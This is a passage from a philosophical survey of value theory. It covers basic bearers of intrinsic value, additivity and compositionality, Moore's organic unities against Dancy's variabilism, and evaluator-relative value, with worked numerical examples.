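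Michael Zimmerman's early definition makes basic states look even more like atoms, because it says a state has basic value if it has value and none of its proper parts does. Perrine objects that a basic state can have valuable parts. Suppose the basic state is that Tully acted kindly from a stable character trait, with benevolence in proportion to the act. The less specific fact that he acted kindly from such a trait with some benevolence also seems appropriate to value, and it is plausibly part of the first fact. On Perrine's own account, a basic state contains all the information that affects which attitudes are appropriate, and no more, so it need not be the least detailed state that has value. "George experiences some pleasure in his beer" is not basic because it omits how much pleasure he gets, but a basic state would not include that it was a Tuesday, since the day doesn't affect which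 attitudes are appropriate.

We can also avoid double counting without using indivisible parts. If three goods are worth 10, 20 and 30, we can treat the first two as a single part worth 30 and add the third to get the correct total of 60. Any division gives the correct total if its parts cover the whole and don't overlap.

Disjunctions raise a further difficulty. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John's pleasure is worth 10 and Jane's displeasure is worth −20, so both together are worth −10. Adding these values doesn't tell us what it is worth that John is pleased or Jane is displeased. Zimmerman holds that disjunctive states have no intrinsic value at all, and Schwarz agrees about many of them. He thinks that if the only things you want for their own sake are to be rich and to be famous, each has intrinsic value for you, but the disjunction "rich or famous" has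 none.

Brown considers a strict version of Zimmerman's view, on which a proposition has a definite value only if all the ways it could be true are equally good. "John is pleased" fails this test because it is true in some excellent worlds and some terrible ones. Only complete outcomes pass, so a restriction meant to let us add up small goods would leave only the largest bearers of value. Someone who believes in small bearers can reply that the rest of the world is irrelevant to how good John's pleasure is in itself, but people who start from whole lives or whole worlds deny this.

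### Whole lives and whole worlds

Feldman's own requirements can lead to larger bearers of value, because a basic state must include anything in its surroundings that affects its value. As Raibley explains, Feldman holds that nothing in the surroundings can cancel a basic value. If a state has a basic value of 5 for someone, any world that contains it must be 5 units better for that person than an otherwise identical world without it. If happiness is worthless when it is undeserved, then happiness alone is not basic, and the basic state must include whether the person deserves it.

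The basic bearer of value may have to be as large as a whole life. Antti Kauppinen, among others, thinks that the value of a moment derives from what it contributes to the person's life. Raibley observes that this view is compatible with Feldman's framework, since "the basics are just very large". Miles Tucker also counts lives among the bearers of value, but for a different reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks that only concrete things, which exist in space and time and have effects, can be intrinsically good, and that abstract states of affairs can only model them.

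If we start from whole lives, Raibley notes, we may be unable to say how good a moment is for someone until we see how their life turns out. Yet a nurse who relieves a patient's pain seems to know that the next hour will be better for the patient, whatever happens years later. A defender of Kauppinen's view could reply that she knows only that such relief usually improves a life. This is a less natural description of what she knows, but knowing it may be enough to justify relieving the pain.

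It is also unclear why lives should be the largest bearers of value. An egalitarian who objects to inequality only between people who trade with each other can't evaluate a population one life at a time. If the context of a moment is a reason to treat lives rather than moments as the bearers of value, there may be a similar reason to move from lives to worlds. But if only worlds bear value, the value of a world can't be calculated from the values of its parts.

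Weirich divides a world into two parts, an option's consequences and all other events, and claims only that their utilities determine the utility of the world. Both parts are enormous and can be divided further, and his claim requires neither atoms nor undivided worlds.

### Pleasure without a smallest part

Suppose someone enjoys a steady pleasure worth 2 units per hour for three hours. The whole period is worth 6. The first hour is worth 2 and the remaining two hours are worth 4, which makes 6 again, as do six half-hours worth 1 each. If the rate of pleasure r varies over time, the value of the period from time s to time t is the area under the curve:

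V(s, t) = ∫ₛᵗ r(x) dx.

This value is additive for every division into non-overlapping periods, and every period can be divided into shorter ones. Only instants are indivisible, but each instant lasts no time and is therefore worth 0, and adding zeros does not give 6. Value can thus be additive, and so compositional, without being built from indivisible parts.

An atomist might reply that the person's level of enjoyment at each instant, here always 2, determines the total, but a level is a rate of value, not an amount, just as a speed is not a distance. Even all the levels in order do not determine the total. One hour at level 2 is worth 2, and two hours at level 2 are worth 4. Yet we can pair each instant of the single hour with the instant twice as far into the longer period, so that every instant has exactly one partner at the same level and the order is the same. The total also depends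 on how long the period lasts, and no single instant has a length.

Feldman avoids instants by dividing time into very short intervals that don't overlap. With one-second intervals, the three hours of pleasure contain 10,800 parts worth 1/1,800 each, for a total of 6. Half-second intervals give the same total, so nothing about the value of the pleasure makes the second its natural unit. If time had smallest steps, there would be atoms, but the total would be the same either way.

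Zimmerman's later definition of basic value, which Perrine quotes, makes an exception for purely temporal parts. Without the exception, an hour of steady pleasure would not have basic value, because its half-hours are valuable. The half-hours would not have it either, because the quarter-hours within them are valuable, and so on without end. With the exception, the hour and its half-hours can all have basic value. But then adding up every basic value would count the same pleasure repeatedly, so we still have to add up only periods that don't overlap.

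Other goods may be less divisible than pleasure. Raibley doubts that instants, or even Feldman's tiny intervals, can have value for people on most theories of well-being, since no event is instantaneous. It is hard to see how a thousandth of a second of friendship could have value. If friendship has value only over longer episodes, some valuable episodes may be too short to divide into valuable parts. Atomism could then be true of friendship and false of pleasure.

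### Propositions that always divide

The decision theory behind Jeffrey's averaging rule assigns desirabilities to propositions, which need not be built from indivisible parts. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved a theorem that shows when a person's preferences fit the theory. In his version, every proposition that could be true divides into more specific ones. "It will rain tomorrow" divides into "it will rain and this coin will land heads" and "it will rain and this coin will land tails", and a second toss divides each of these again. Mathematicians call such a system of propositions an atomless algebra. No proposition in it is specific enough to describe a complete world, so a person can rank its propositions without ranking complete worlds.

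The parts of a disjunction, in this setting, are the different ways it could be true. (Brown's usage is the reverse.) If A and B can't both be true, and each has a positive probability, the averaging rule for desirabilities D and probabilities P is

D(A or B) = [P(A)D(A) + P(B)D(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

If A is worth 10 and B is worth 0, the disjunction "A or B" is worth 5 when A and B are equally probable. When A has probability 0.3 and B has probability 0.1, the disjunction is worth (3 + 0)/0.4 = 7.5.

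Both cases can arise for one person at one time. Suppose a raffle ticket can win only one prize. A trip to Italy and a trip to Greece are each worth 10, and a pen is worth 0. The probability of winning is 0.3 for Italy and 0.1 each for Greece and the pen. "Greece or the pen" is then worth 5, and "Italy or the pen" is worth 7.5. The two trips are equally desirable, but replacing one with the other changes the desirability of the whole, so desirabilities alone are not compositional.

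Pairs of probability and desirability are. If A has the pair (p, u) and B has the pair (q, v), "A or B" has the pair

(p + q, (pu + qv)/(p + q)).

Italy (0.3, 10) and the pen (0.1, 0) combine to give (0.4, 7.5). Adding Greece (0.1, 10) gives (0.5, 8). Combining the two trips first gives (0.4, 10), and adding the pen then gives (0.5, 8) again. The same rule applies however finely we divide the propositions.

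It works because probability multiplied by desirability is additive. This product is 3 for Italy, 0 for the pen, and 0.4 × 7.5 = 3 for "Italy or the pen". The product behaves like the total pleasure in a period, and desirability behaves like the average rate of pleasure. If someone has one period with an average rate of 10 and another with an average rate of 0, we can't calculate the overall average without knowing how long each period lasted.

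Most of this division is arguably pointless, because once we know which medal an athlete wins, the result of a coin toss makes no difference to anything the athlete cares about. Brown groups together worlds that differ only in irrelevant ways and, for simplicity, assumes that the number of groups is finite. That assumption is reasonable if the athlete cares only about medals, but less so if someone cares how long a pleasure lasts, because between any two durations there is a third. If the probability is spread smoothly over the durations, the proposition that the pleasure lasts exactly three hours has probability zero, and dividing by that probability is undefined. Brown's method also cannot be applied in an atomless algebra, because it works backwards from complete outcomes and such an algebra has none.

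Weirich's intrinsic utility depends only on what a proposition implies, not on what is probable, so it need not follow Jeffrey's averaging rule. The failure of desirabilities to compose therefore does not refute him.

### Indivisible parts that do not compose

Indivisible parts don't guarantee compositionality either. Half a glove is useless, but the utility of each glove on its own doesn't determine the utility of a pair. In Brown's example, the smallest reasons for choosing a drink are that it contains coffee, that it contains whisky and that it contains milk. Suppose that coffee and whisky each have a weight of 5 on their own and milk has a weight of 1. Coffee with milk has a weight of 7, but whisky with milk has a weight of only 2. No function F can give the weight of each combination from the weights of its parts, because F(5, 1) would have to equal both 7 and 2.

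Brown grants that someone could deny that these are the real reasons, and appeal instead to, say, how the drink tastes. But he would rather not use a structural principle to decide which reasons we may recognise. He distinguishes two ways of measuring what a part contributes, and compares them to weighing a bicycle's handlebar by itself and weighing the bicycle with and without it. The two methods give the same result for a handlebar but not for milk, which contributes 1 alone, 7 − 5 = 2 in coffee, and 2 − 5 = −3 in whisky.

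He concludes that the largest reasons are fundamental, a view he calls "Wholism". He argues that what we ought to do depends only on our overall reasons, so if two ways of weighing reasons agree about every whole, they never disagree about what to do, and there is no practical need to distinguish them. He also thinks we should not accept Atomism alongside Wholism. The obvious way to combine the two views is to add up the weights that reasons have in isolation, but this implies that milk improves coffee if and only if it improves whisky, and he has found no plausible alternative.

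But the second way of weighing the handlebar provides one. Coffee and whisky each have a weight of 5 alone. Milk contributes 2 to coffee, for a total of 7, and −3 to whisky, for a total of 2. With more ingredients, we can add them one at a time and sum their contributions. The weights of the smallest reasons, taken across all the drinks that contain them, therefore determine the weights of the wholes, and vice versa. This satisfies both of Brown's definitions, even though milk improves coffee and spoils whisky.

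These definitions state which weights determine which others, but not which explain which. With drinks, the explanation seems to start from the whole, since few people could say what milk contributes to whisky without tasting or imagining the mixture. With jobs, it seems to start from the parts, since most people have a view about the salary and the commute before they have one about the job as a whole.

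## Invariance: whether a part keeps its utility in every context

In Brown's example, milk improves coffee and spoils whisky. Perhaps the milk itself is better in coffee than in whisky. Or perhaps it is worth the same in every drink, and some mixtures are better or worse than their ingredients. Invariance is the assumption that a part has the same utility in every context, so it is compatible only with the second description. In symbols,

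U(x | c) = U(x)

for every part x and every context c, where U(x | c) is the utility of x in context c and U(x) is its isolated utility.

Nobody accepts invariance for instrumental value, since an umbrella is worth more in the rain. The dispute is about things that are good for their own sake, and many apparent counterexamples fail once we focus on these. For example, the same joke may delight wedding guests and appal mourners, but the delight and the dismay are different things, and each might have the same value wherever it occurs. Similarly, a wine that tastes sour after chocolate gives less pleasure than it does after cheese, so these are two different pleasures rather than one pleasure whose value changes. In a real counterexample, the part itself must stay exactly the same while its value changes with its surroundings.

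### Rankings, scales and descriptions

Invariance requires a part to have the same amount of utility in every context, while separability requires only a constant ranking. Apples were separable from bananas because more apples were always better, yet the first apple added 4 units of utility without bananas and only 1 with them. If the apple's utility in each context is the amount it adds, invariance fails.

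Two other principles are also called invariance. The first concerns changes of scale. Nebel (2023), in *Ethics without numbers*, discusses "informational invariance", which applies to rules that rank alternatives by how well off everyone is in them. It requires such a rule to give the same ranking for any two sets of numbers that represent the same facts about wellbeing, just as measurements in grams and kilograms can represent the same masses. Nebel objects that we can't tell from the numbers alone whether wellbeing has changed or only the unit has. If every number doubles, everyone may be twice as well off, or the unit may have halved.

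Invariance in Weirich's sense concerns only real changes in utility. A pleasure that scores 5 out of 10 at home and 50 out of 100 abroad has the same utility in both places. We need a single scale to compare contexts, because a theorist who could pick a new unit for each one could make any positive utility look constant. But no change of unit can turn a positive utility into a negative one.

In decision theory, "invariance" can also mean that a preference between options shouldn't depend on how they are described. A patient who accepts an operation that 90 in 100 people survive should also accept it when told that 10 in 100 die, because it is the same operation. Someone whose preferences never depend on wording could still think that pleasure is worth less in a bad setting than in a good one.

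### Moore's argument and the isolation test

Moore's argument for invariance starts from the premise that a thing's intrinsic value depends only on its intrinsic properties, those it has apart from its relations to other things. He adds that these properties are the same in every whole to which the thing belongs, and concludes that its intrinsic value is too. *Brown and Moore's Value Invariabilism vs Dancy's Variabilism* (Fletcher 2010) explains that Moore extended this to copies, so anything with the same intrinsic properties must be good to the same degree.

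The second premise is hard to dispute once we count the sour wine and the pleasant wine as giving different pleasures. The first premise is controversial. It also supports Moore's isolation test, which asks whether a thing would be good if it existed by itself. Moore used the test against hedonism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he compared a world containing only pleasure with one containing slightly less pleasure but also knowledge, love, moral qualities and the enjoyment of beauty. He thought it absurd to call the world with only pleasure better.

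If invariance is true, a judgment of a thing's value in isolation also holds for its value as part of a larger whole. Otherwise, the isolation test shows only what the thing is worth alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts the availability of this test as an advantage for Moore, because his opponents need a more direct way to see what is good in a given setting. The test's convenience is a reason to hope that invariance is true, but it isn't evidence for it.

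Taken literally, the test also requires us to imagine a world that contains only John's being pleased, which is impossible because John would have to exist too. Zimmerman (2015), in *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities*, therefore follows the philosopher Noah Lemos in using a different test. We think about John's being pleased, ignore everything else about the situation, and ask what attitude toward his being pleased would be fitting.

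### Pens, stamps and frying pans

Christine Korsgaard challenged Moore's first premise by separating two distinctions that philosophers had treated as one. The first is between final value, which a thing has for its own sake, and instrumental value. The second is between value that comes from a thing's intrinsic properties and value that comes from its relations to other things. A thing could then be good for its own sake because of its relations. Korsgaard's example, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is a gorgeously enamelled frying pan, which is good for its own sake because of the role it plays in our lives.

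Other examples include Lincoln's pen, from Shelly Kagan, and a dress that belonged to Princess Diana, from Wlodek Rabinowicz and Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen. A pen from the same batch might match Lincoln's in every intrinsic property yet lack its final value. If so, Moore's first premise is false of final value.

Monroe Beardsley's example of a rare stamp shows how this threatens invariance. Suppose a collector values the stamp for its own sake because only three exist, and then someone finds ten thousand more in a trunk. The collector's stamp has the same paper, ink and perforations as before, but if its final value depended on its rarity, it has lost that value.

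Defenders of Moore can reply that the value never belonged to the object. W. D. Ross, who held that only facts have intrinsic value, would attribute it to the fact that the pan plays a certain role in our lives. The pan would then have only extrinsic value, through its connection with that fact. Likewise, when the trunk turns up, the fact that this stamp is one of three ceases to be a fact rather than becoming less valuable.

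Tucker (2017), in *The Concept of Intrinsic Goodness*, also replies that the pen, the dress and a mink coat, another of Korsgaard's examples, don't count as finally valuable even on Moore's critics' own accounts of final value. He adds that "final value" is ambiguous. If it means value as an end, he thinks we can refuse to separate it from intrinsic value. If it means value that doesn't derive from the value of anything else, he thinks intrinsic value is still its most important kind.

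Critics of Ross's approach say it distorts what people value. A visitor who queues to see Lincoln's pen seems to care about the pen, and not only about a fact she could have read in a book. The critics grant that the fact may be valuable, but they think the pen may be too. Moving the value to a fact is also a problem for anyone who wants invariance to be a substantial claim. If every relation that affects a thing's value becomes part of what has the value, there can be no counterexamples. Invariance would then be true, but the collector could no longer use it to work out what to expect when the trunk turns up.

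### Pleasure in another's pain

Suppose John is pleased at Mary's pain. Taken alone, the pleasure is worth +5 and the pain −5. If both parts keep these utilities and the utility of the whole is their sum, the total is 0. That is better than −5, the total if Mary suffers the same pain and nobody enjoys it. Yet most people think that John's enjoyment makes the situation worse. Let us suppose that they are right and that the total is −8. At least three accounts give this result:

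| Account | Pleasure | Pain | The combination as such | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore | +5 | −5 | −8 | −8 |
| Dancy | −3 | −5 | 0 | −8 |
| A third account | +5 | −13 | 0 | −8 |

On Moore's account, each part has the same value in every context, and their combination has a further value. Moore called this further value the value of a thing "as a whole", and the total, which includes the parts, its value "on the whole". The two are equal here only because the pleasure and the pain cancel out. If the pleasure were +7, the value as a whole would still be −8, but the value on the whole would be −6. As Zimmerman notes, Moore's own view of pleasure was more complicated, but this is the standard way to treat the case as an organic unity.

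Moore's account also shows that invariance doesn't imply separability. Pleasure is always better in itself than no pleasure, but adding it to Mary's pain lowers the total from −5 to −8.

On Dancy's account, the pleasure itself is bad in this setting. In *Are there organic unities?*, Dancy (2003) argues that even intrinsic value can vary with context. Fletcher calls this view variabilism and notes that it allows a thing to have opposite values in two contexts. Dancy also distinguishes the value a part has in a whole from the value it contributes to that whole. A part may contribute less value than it has, so the whole may be worth less than the sum of its parts, but never more. The table shows the simplest case, in which the parts contribute all the value they have.

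The third account also gives up invariance, but on this account the pain becomes worse, not the pleasure. This raises a question for Dancy, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Brown. Why should the pleasure be bad because of its object, rather than the pain worse because someone enjoys it? Moore doesn't face this question, because he attributes the extra badness to the combination of the pleasure and the pain. At most, he needs to explain why we tend to blame the pleasure.

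Zimmerman, following Lemos and Roderick Chisholm, points out that John may be wrong to think that Mary is in pain, and Dancy can use this point in reply. If a doctor has secretly relieved her pain and John goes on gloating, then on the third account no pain is left to be made worse, so the total rises to +5, as if John were enjoying a sunset. On Dancy's account the total is −3, provided that John's attitude, and not the pain itself, spoils the pleasure. Anyone who thinks that the gloating is still bad has a reason to reject the third account.

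Moore's result depends on what the −8 is assigned to. If it is assigned to the combination of John's pleasure with a real pain, removing the pain also removes the −8, and Moore's total is also +5. But Chisholm and Lemos treat the gloating itself as the organic unity, whether or not the pain is real. The pleasure is then worth +5 and the gloating as a whole −8, so the total is −3, the same as Dancy's. Restoring Mary's pain brings both totals back to −8.

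### Are contextual values redundant?

Brown defends Moore in *Two Kinds of Holism about Values*. His main objection is that Dancy posits more values than we need. On Dancy's view, John's pleasure has a value of +5 considered by itself and a value of −3 as part of the malicious episode. But to decide whether the episode is worse than pain that nobody enjoys, we compare the episode's value, −8, with the pain's, −5. We would also need the +5 to compare the episode with a world that contains only pleasure. We never need the −3, so Brown considers it redundant.

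Fletcher replies with a different example. A takes pleasure in believing that B admires him. In fact B may admire him, be indifferent to him or loathe him. Fletcher gives the pleasure alone a value of +5, and the three attitudes values of +5, 0 and −5. On Moore's view, he suggests, the wholes might be worth +20, +3 and −10. The rest of this table follows by arithmetic, if we assume that on Dancy's view the parts contribute all their value and only the pleasure changes:

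| B's attitude | Total | Moore: pleasure + attitude + combination | Dancy: pleasure in context + attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admiration | +20 | 5 + 5 + 10 | 15 + 5 |
| Indifference | +3 | 5 + 0 − 2 | 3 + 0 |
| Loathing | −10 | 5 − 5 − 10 | −5 − 5 |

Most people would say that A's pleasure is better if B really does admire him. The view that the pleasure is equally good either way is simple but contradicts this judgement. The view that we are really judging larger wholes, which include B's attitude, is consistent with the judgement but needs a separate object of evaluation for each attitude B might have. Moore's view therefore needs as many objects of evaluation as Dancy's needs values, and Fletcher concludes that neither view is simpler.

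The table supports his claim. Moore gives the three combinations values of +10, −2 and −10. On Dancy's view, the pleasure changes from its isolated value of +5 by the same amounts. This translation works in general. If Moore values a whole at U(x) + U(y) + w, where w is the value of the combination as such, Dancy can reach the same total by giving x a value of U(x) + w in that context and keeping y's value at U(y).

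Fletcher also suspects that Moore's defenders change what is being evaluated. Suppose we approve of a punishment and then learn that the person was innocent. We seem to have changed our minds about the same thing, the infliction of that pain, rather than started to evaluate something else. Fletcher doesn't think this refutes invariance, only that its defenders have more to explain.

Counting values doesn't fully answer Brown, because his complaint was that some of them have no use. Everyone needs the totals to compare outcomes. Dancy's extra values are useful only if they help us find or explain those totals. If we arrive at −3 by subtracting the pain's −5 from a total of −8, the −3 does neither. But it partly explains why the total is so low if we can tell that John's glee is bad before we evaluate the whole episode. Moore's −8 for the combination is likewise useful only if it helps us find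 or explain the total.

### What could decide between accounts that agree on every total

In his survey *Value Theory*, Thomas Hurka distinguishes two interpretations of Moore's principle of organic unities. On the holistic interpretation, the parts keep their values and the whole has an additional value. On the variability interpretation, the parts' values change when they enter the whole. Hurka holds that the two can always yield the same totals, and that sometimes there is no reason to prefer one to the other. For example, John Stuart Mill thought that reading poetry has value only if the reader enjoys it. We can say that enjoyment makes the reading valuable, or that the reading is still worth nothing and the value belongs to the combination of reading and enjoyment.

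In other cases one interpretation fits better. If someone pursues a goal for years and finally succeeds, we usually think the success makes her efforts more valuable, which favours variability. If two people are equally happy, the equality doesn't make either person's happiness better, so an egalitarian should attribute the value of equality to the relation between them, as the holistic interpretation does.

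How we should feel about a part can also help to decide whether its value changes with context. Hurka considers the view that it is good that wrongdoers suffer deserved punishment. If desert turned the pain from purely bad to purely good, the right response to it would be simple pleasure. He thinks the best response is a sombre mix of satisfaction that justice is being done and distress at the suffering, which makes sense if the pain is still bad as pain. Similarly, it is good that a sympathetic friend is pained by our troubles, but we sometimes keep bad news from her to spare her the pain.

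Malicious pleasure does not seem to call for such a mixture. Zimmerman appeals to the widely held principle that if something is good for its own sake, it is fitting to favour it for its own sake. He sees nothing to celebrate when John enjoys Mary's pain, not even John's enjoyment. Hurka reports that some philosophers think the malice destroys the value of the pleasure, while others think the pleasure is still good but the malice outweighs it. Someone who thinks malice destroys the value of sadistic pleasure but treats deserved pain holistically must combine the two interpretations. This is consistent, but it gives up invariance, which is a claim about every part in every context.

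Zimmerman suggests a way to keep invariance. On his view, "John is pleased" has no value at all, which is different from having a value of zero. It doesn't specify whether John's pleasure is innocent or malicious, so we should withhold judgement about it. The smallest state with a value is the more specific one, that John is pleased at Mary's pain. In our example, this state is worth −3 and Mary's pain is worth −5, and the total value of −8 is their sum. Malicious pleasure of this kind can be worth −3 wherever it occurs.

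Lemos objects that this breaks the rules of the isolation test. We were supposed to consider only John's being pleased, but Zimmerman reaches his verdict by considering the larger states that might contain it. Zimmerman replies that he mentions them only to prevent a confusion between "John is pleased" and "John is just pleased", where the second means that his pleasure is neither appropriate nor inappropriate. Being just pleased may well be good. But John isn't just pleased when he gloats, so we can learn nothing about the parts of gloating from the value of that state.

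This is a good reply to anyone who infers the value of John's pleasure from the value of pleasure in an otherwise empty world. But, as Zimmerman accepts, it doesn't show that "John is pleased" has no value. Lemos, who defends Moore in *A Defense of Organic Unities*, also points out that we would surely prefer John's being pleased to Jane's being in pain, which is puzzling if neither has any value. Zimmerman answers that we prefer the first for the sake of the more specific states that make these descriptions true, such as an intense pleasure or a long pain.

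Sympathy is a harder case for him. He once thought that a sympathetic person's pain, like John's pleasure, was too unspecific to have value. He now accepts, for the sake of argument, that the pain is bad even when the sympathy as a whole is good. To avoid an organic unity, he suggests that the whole has another valuable part, the person's experiencing an appropriate emotion. He admits he has no argument that this part has the right value to balance the pain.

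Both sides also appeal to reasons for action. Brown argues that invariance preserves a necessary connection between values and reasons that Dancy accepts, while Dancy thinks the connection favours variability. Our example suggests an argument for Dancy's view. If John's pleasure is worth +5, as Moore says, we should have some reason to protect it. But preventing it would raise the total from −8 to −5, so it seems that we have a reason to prevent something good and none to protect it. A defender of Moore can answer that we do have a reason to protect the pleasure, and a stronger one to prevent the gloating. Whether that is plausible depends on whether we feel even slight regret when someone spoils John's fun, which is again a question about fitting attitudes.

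Zimmerman doubts that the dispute matters much in practice, because we choose between wholes and both sides usually agree about the value of the wholes. But people also admire, regret and resent parts of what happens. A judge who thinks that deserved pain is purely good may pass the same sentences as one who thinks it is still bad as pain, but have quite a different attitude to the people she sentences.

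### Invariance and compositionality

Invariance can hold where compositionality fails. Suppose John climbs a mountain and is pleased at the ache in his own legs, which is as bad as Mary's pain. On Moore's account, the pleasure is worth +5 in both cases and the pain −5. Enjoying one's own aching legs is not malicious, so the combination adds nothing and the total is 0. F would therefore have to assign the pair (+5, −5) both −8, for John's pleasure at Mary's pain, and 0, for his pleasure at his own. The arrangement of the parts cannot explain the difference, since in both cases someone is pleased at a pain.

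Compositionality can also hold where invariance fails. On Dancy's account, John's pleasure in Mary's pain is worth −3, his pleasure in his own ache is worth +5, and each pain is worth −5. Adding the parts' utilities in each context gives −8 for the first case and 0 for the second, so addition yields both totals even though the pleasure's utility changes. Addition also fits Fletcher's three wholes, where the pleasures are worth +15, +3 and −5.

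## Nonrelativism: whether utility is the same for every agent

Nonrelativism rules out a garage that is worth a great deal to a driver and nothing to a cyclist, because it doesn't let a part's utility vary with the agent or with background considerations. If U_a(x) is the utility of x for an agent a, nonrelativism requires

U_a(x) = U_b(x)

for every part x and any two agents a and b.

Utility can be relative to an agent without depending on context. For example, a child's rescue might have a utility of 10 for one parent and 4 for another in every context. The reverse is also possible, since everyone might agree that a joke is good at a wedding and bad at a funeral.

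### Four claims that are easy to confuse

On Weirich's definition, utility measures the desires of a rational ideal agent, so every utility belongs to some agent. This alone doesn't make utility relative, because all such agents might want the same things equally strongly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* warns against a similar inference, since a theory may hold that reasons depend on what people would want if they were well informed and still be neutral about whether people should favour themselves.

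The claim that what is good for one person may not be good for another is different from relativism, and nonrelativists have no reason to deny it. Regan (1983), in *Against Evaluator Relativity*, imagines that Jones's hated uncle dies on the verge of discovering a cure for Alzheimer's disease and leaves Jones a fortune. The death serves Jones's interests and harms many other people. Jones himself can accept all this and still conclude that the death was bad.

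Evaluator relativity is the claim that how good a state of affairs is depends on who evaluates it. Cullity (2015), in *Neutral and Relative Value*, describes two parents whose children compete for a job. When one parent's daughter gets the job over the other's son, her parent celebrates and his is disappointed, and neither parent seems to be making a mistake. One could reply that they are evaluating different things, her success and his failure, so Cullity changes the example to one where the children apply for different, equally good jobs and both succeed. Each parent can see that two good things have happened, but it makes sense for each to value their own child's success more.

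The agent-relative value of a daughter's success for her parent needn't depend on whether the parent benefits from it or believes it is good. A parent with a depressive illness might be unmoved by the news, but the success would still be worth celebrating for that parent. Fletcher, in *The Locative Analysis of Good For Formulated and Defended*, also distinguishes what contributes to a person's wellbeing from what has agent-relative value for them, and both from what they merely believe to be good.

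Some people think that moral truth is relative to a culture or standard. On this view, "parents should favour their own children" might be true by one society's standards and false by another's. Evaluator relativity doesn't imply this, because its defenders can hold that people in every society should agree that Ann's child matters more relative to Ann, and Ben's child more relative to Ben. Nor does moral relativism imply evaluator relativity, since a society's standards might require everyone to value all children equally.

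If utility is a degree of goodness, nonrelativism rules out evaluator relativity and is compatible with the other three claims. If utility is a strength of desire, nonrelativism implies that rational ideal agents cannot want the same thing to different degrees. The serious dispute is about goodness, because few people would accept nonrelativism about desire, which makes it irrational for Ann to want her own child's rescue more than Ben does.

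### Sen's argument and its use

The economist Amartya Sen introduced evaluator relativity in 1982 as a new form of consequentialism. Consequentialists hold that right acts are those with the best consequences. In Regan's formulation, a consequentialist theory gives each agent a function that assigns values to states of affairs, which the agent should maximise. The theory is evaluator-neutral if everyone has the same function, and evaluator-relative if their functions differ, for example if Jones's gives more weight to Jones's children and Smith's gives more weight to Smith's.

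Sen compares goodness to beauty. Mount Everest may be beautiful from five miles to the south but not from five miles to the east, and both judgements can be objectively true. Sen asks why the moral value of Desdemona's death should not likewise differ between Othello, her husband and killer, and someone uninvolved. On this view value depends on a person's position, so anyone else in Othello's position would have to evaluate the death as he should.

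The appeal to positions also answers the complaint that moral principles must apply to everyone alike. Jones should help his son Tommy and Smith should help his son John, but both actions fall under the same description, helping one's own child. Regan points out that a theory would not meet this requirement if it arbitrarily held that Jones should value wilderness and Smith should value energy-intensive activities.

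Evaluator relativity can let consequentialism account for duties that seem to conflict with it. In an example from Schroeder's *Teleology, Agent-Relative Value, and 'Good'* (2007), Franz should not commit a murder even to stop Hans and Jens from committing one each. Let f, h and j be the badness of a murder by Franz, Hans and Jens on a single scale. Franz's duty then requires that f > h + j. Hans has the same duty, so h > f + j. Adding the two inequalities gives f + h > f + h + 2j, which is impossible if a murder by Jens is bad at all. The contradiction disappears if each agent has a separate scale, on which a murder by that agent is worse than murders by the other two together.

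Promises work the same way. Suppose that, relative to Ann, breaking her own promise has a value of −5 and each promise someone else breaks has a value of −2. She should keep her promise even if breaking it would get two other people to keep theirs, because their two broken promises total −4, which is better than −5. Relative to each of the others, breaking their own promise has a value of −5.

Cullity observes that a single scale can also forbid Franz's murder, if a murder committed to prevent two murders counts as more than twice as bad as an ordinary one. But a single scale has trouble with bystanders. Suppose a man is about to torture one person to save two others from torture, and a woman could stop him. Many people who accept such duties think that he shouldn't torture, but also that she shouldn't intervene, since two people would then suffer instead of one. If the man and woman share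 a scale, she should stop him if the outcome in which he tortures is worse, and he should go ahead if it is better. With separate scales, that outcome can be worse relative to him and better relative to her.

This is a good argument for someone who accepts both verdicts and wants to derive them from the value of outcomes. But one could say that the man's duty doesn't depend on the value of outcomes. *Agent-Relative Restrictions and Agent-Relative Value* argues that restrictions of this kind are incompatible with any theory that grounds all reasons for action in value. Thomas (1997), in *Values, Reasons and Perspectives*, draws on Sen but thinks Sen's idea belongs to the theory of practical reasoning rather than the theory of value.

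### Whether anything is good relative to Ann

Moore objected to the egoist's notion of "my own good". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he took it to mean either that something good is in my possession or that it is good that I possess it. In both cases the goodness is not relative to me, so everyone has a reason to promote it. An egoist who says that each person's own happiness is the only good must then say that Ann's happiness is the only good and that Ben's happiness is the only good, which is a contradiction.

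The egoist can avoid the contradiction by rejecting both interpretations. Smith (2003), in *Neutral and Relative Value after Moore*, suggests that goodness could be a relation between a state and a subject. When Ann calls something good, she would mean good relative to Ann, and Ben would mean good relative to Ben. Ann's happiness could then be the only thing good relative to Ann, and Ben's the only thing good relative to Ben.

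Regan agrees that this is consistent, but he doubts that Sen's analogy makes sense of it. Everest looks different from the south and the east because different patterns of light reach the eye, and we can describe the light without mentioning beauty. If Tommy breaks his leg, Jones and Smith are talking about the same broken leg, and nothing corresponds to the different patterns of light. When Regan tries to understand how the broken leg could be worse from Jones's point of view, the closest he can come is that Jones ought to care more about it than Smith does, which he thinks is a different idea.

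Later defenders of relative value, such as Douglas Portmore and Cullity, explain it in terms of fitting attitudes. On their view, something is good relative to Ann if it is fitting for Ann to favour it. Whether it is fitting to be distraught about Tommy's leg plausibly depends on whether you are his father. This account doesn't explain why fatherhood matters, but a theory of neutral value must likewise explain why, say, pain matters.

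The fitting-attitude account also helps with Regan's main objection. Consequentialists want the goodness of an act's consequences to explain why the act is right. Suppose an act's consequences are good relative to Jones and bad relative to Smith. Regan asks why Jones should be guided by what is good relative to Jones rather than Smith. The fact that he is Jones isn't enough, since he knows just as well what is good relative to Smith. If the theory merely adds that each agent should promote what is good relative to that agent, goodness alone no longer explains what is right.

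On the fitting-attitude account, "better relative to Jones" means that Jones should prefer the outcome. Little more argument is needed to conclude that he should choose it, whatever Smith should prefer. Regan could object that "good relative to Jones" then means only "what Jones is required to bring about", which cannot explain the requirement. But the two phrases differ in meaning, since it can be fitting for a parent to celebrate a job offer that they did nothing to bring about.

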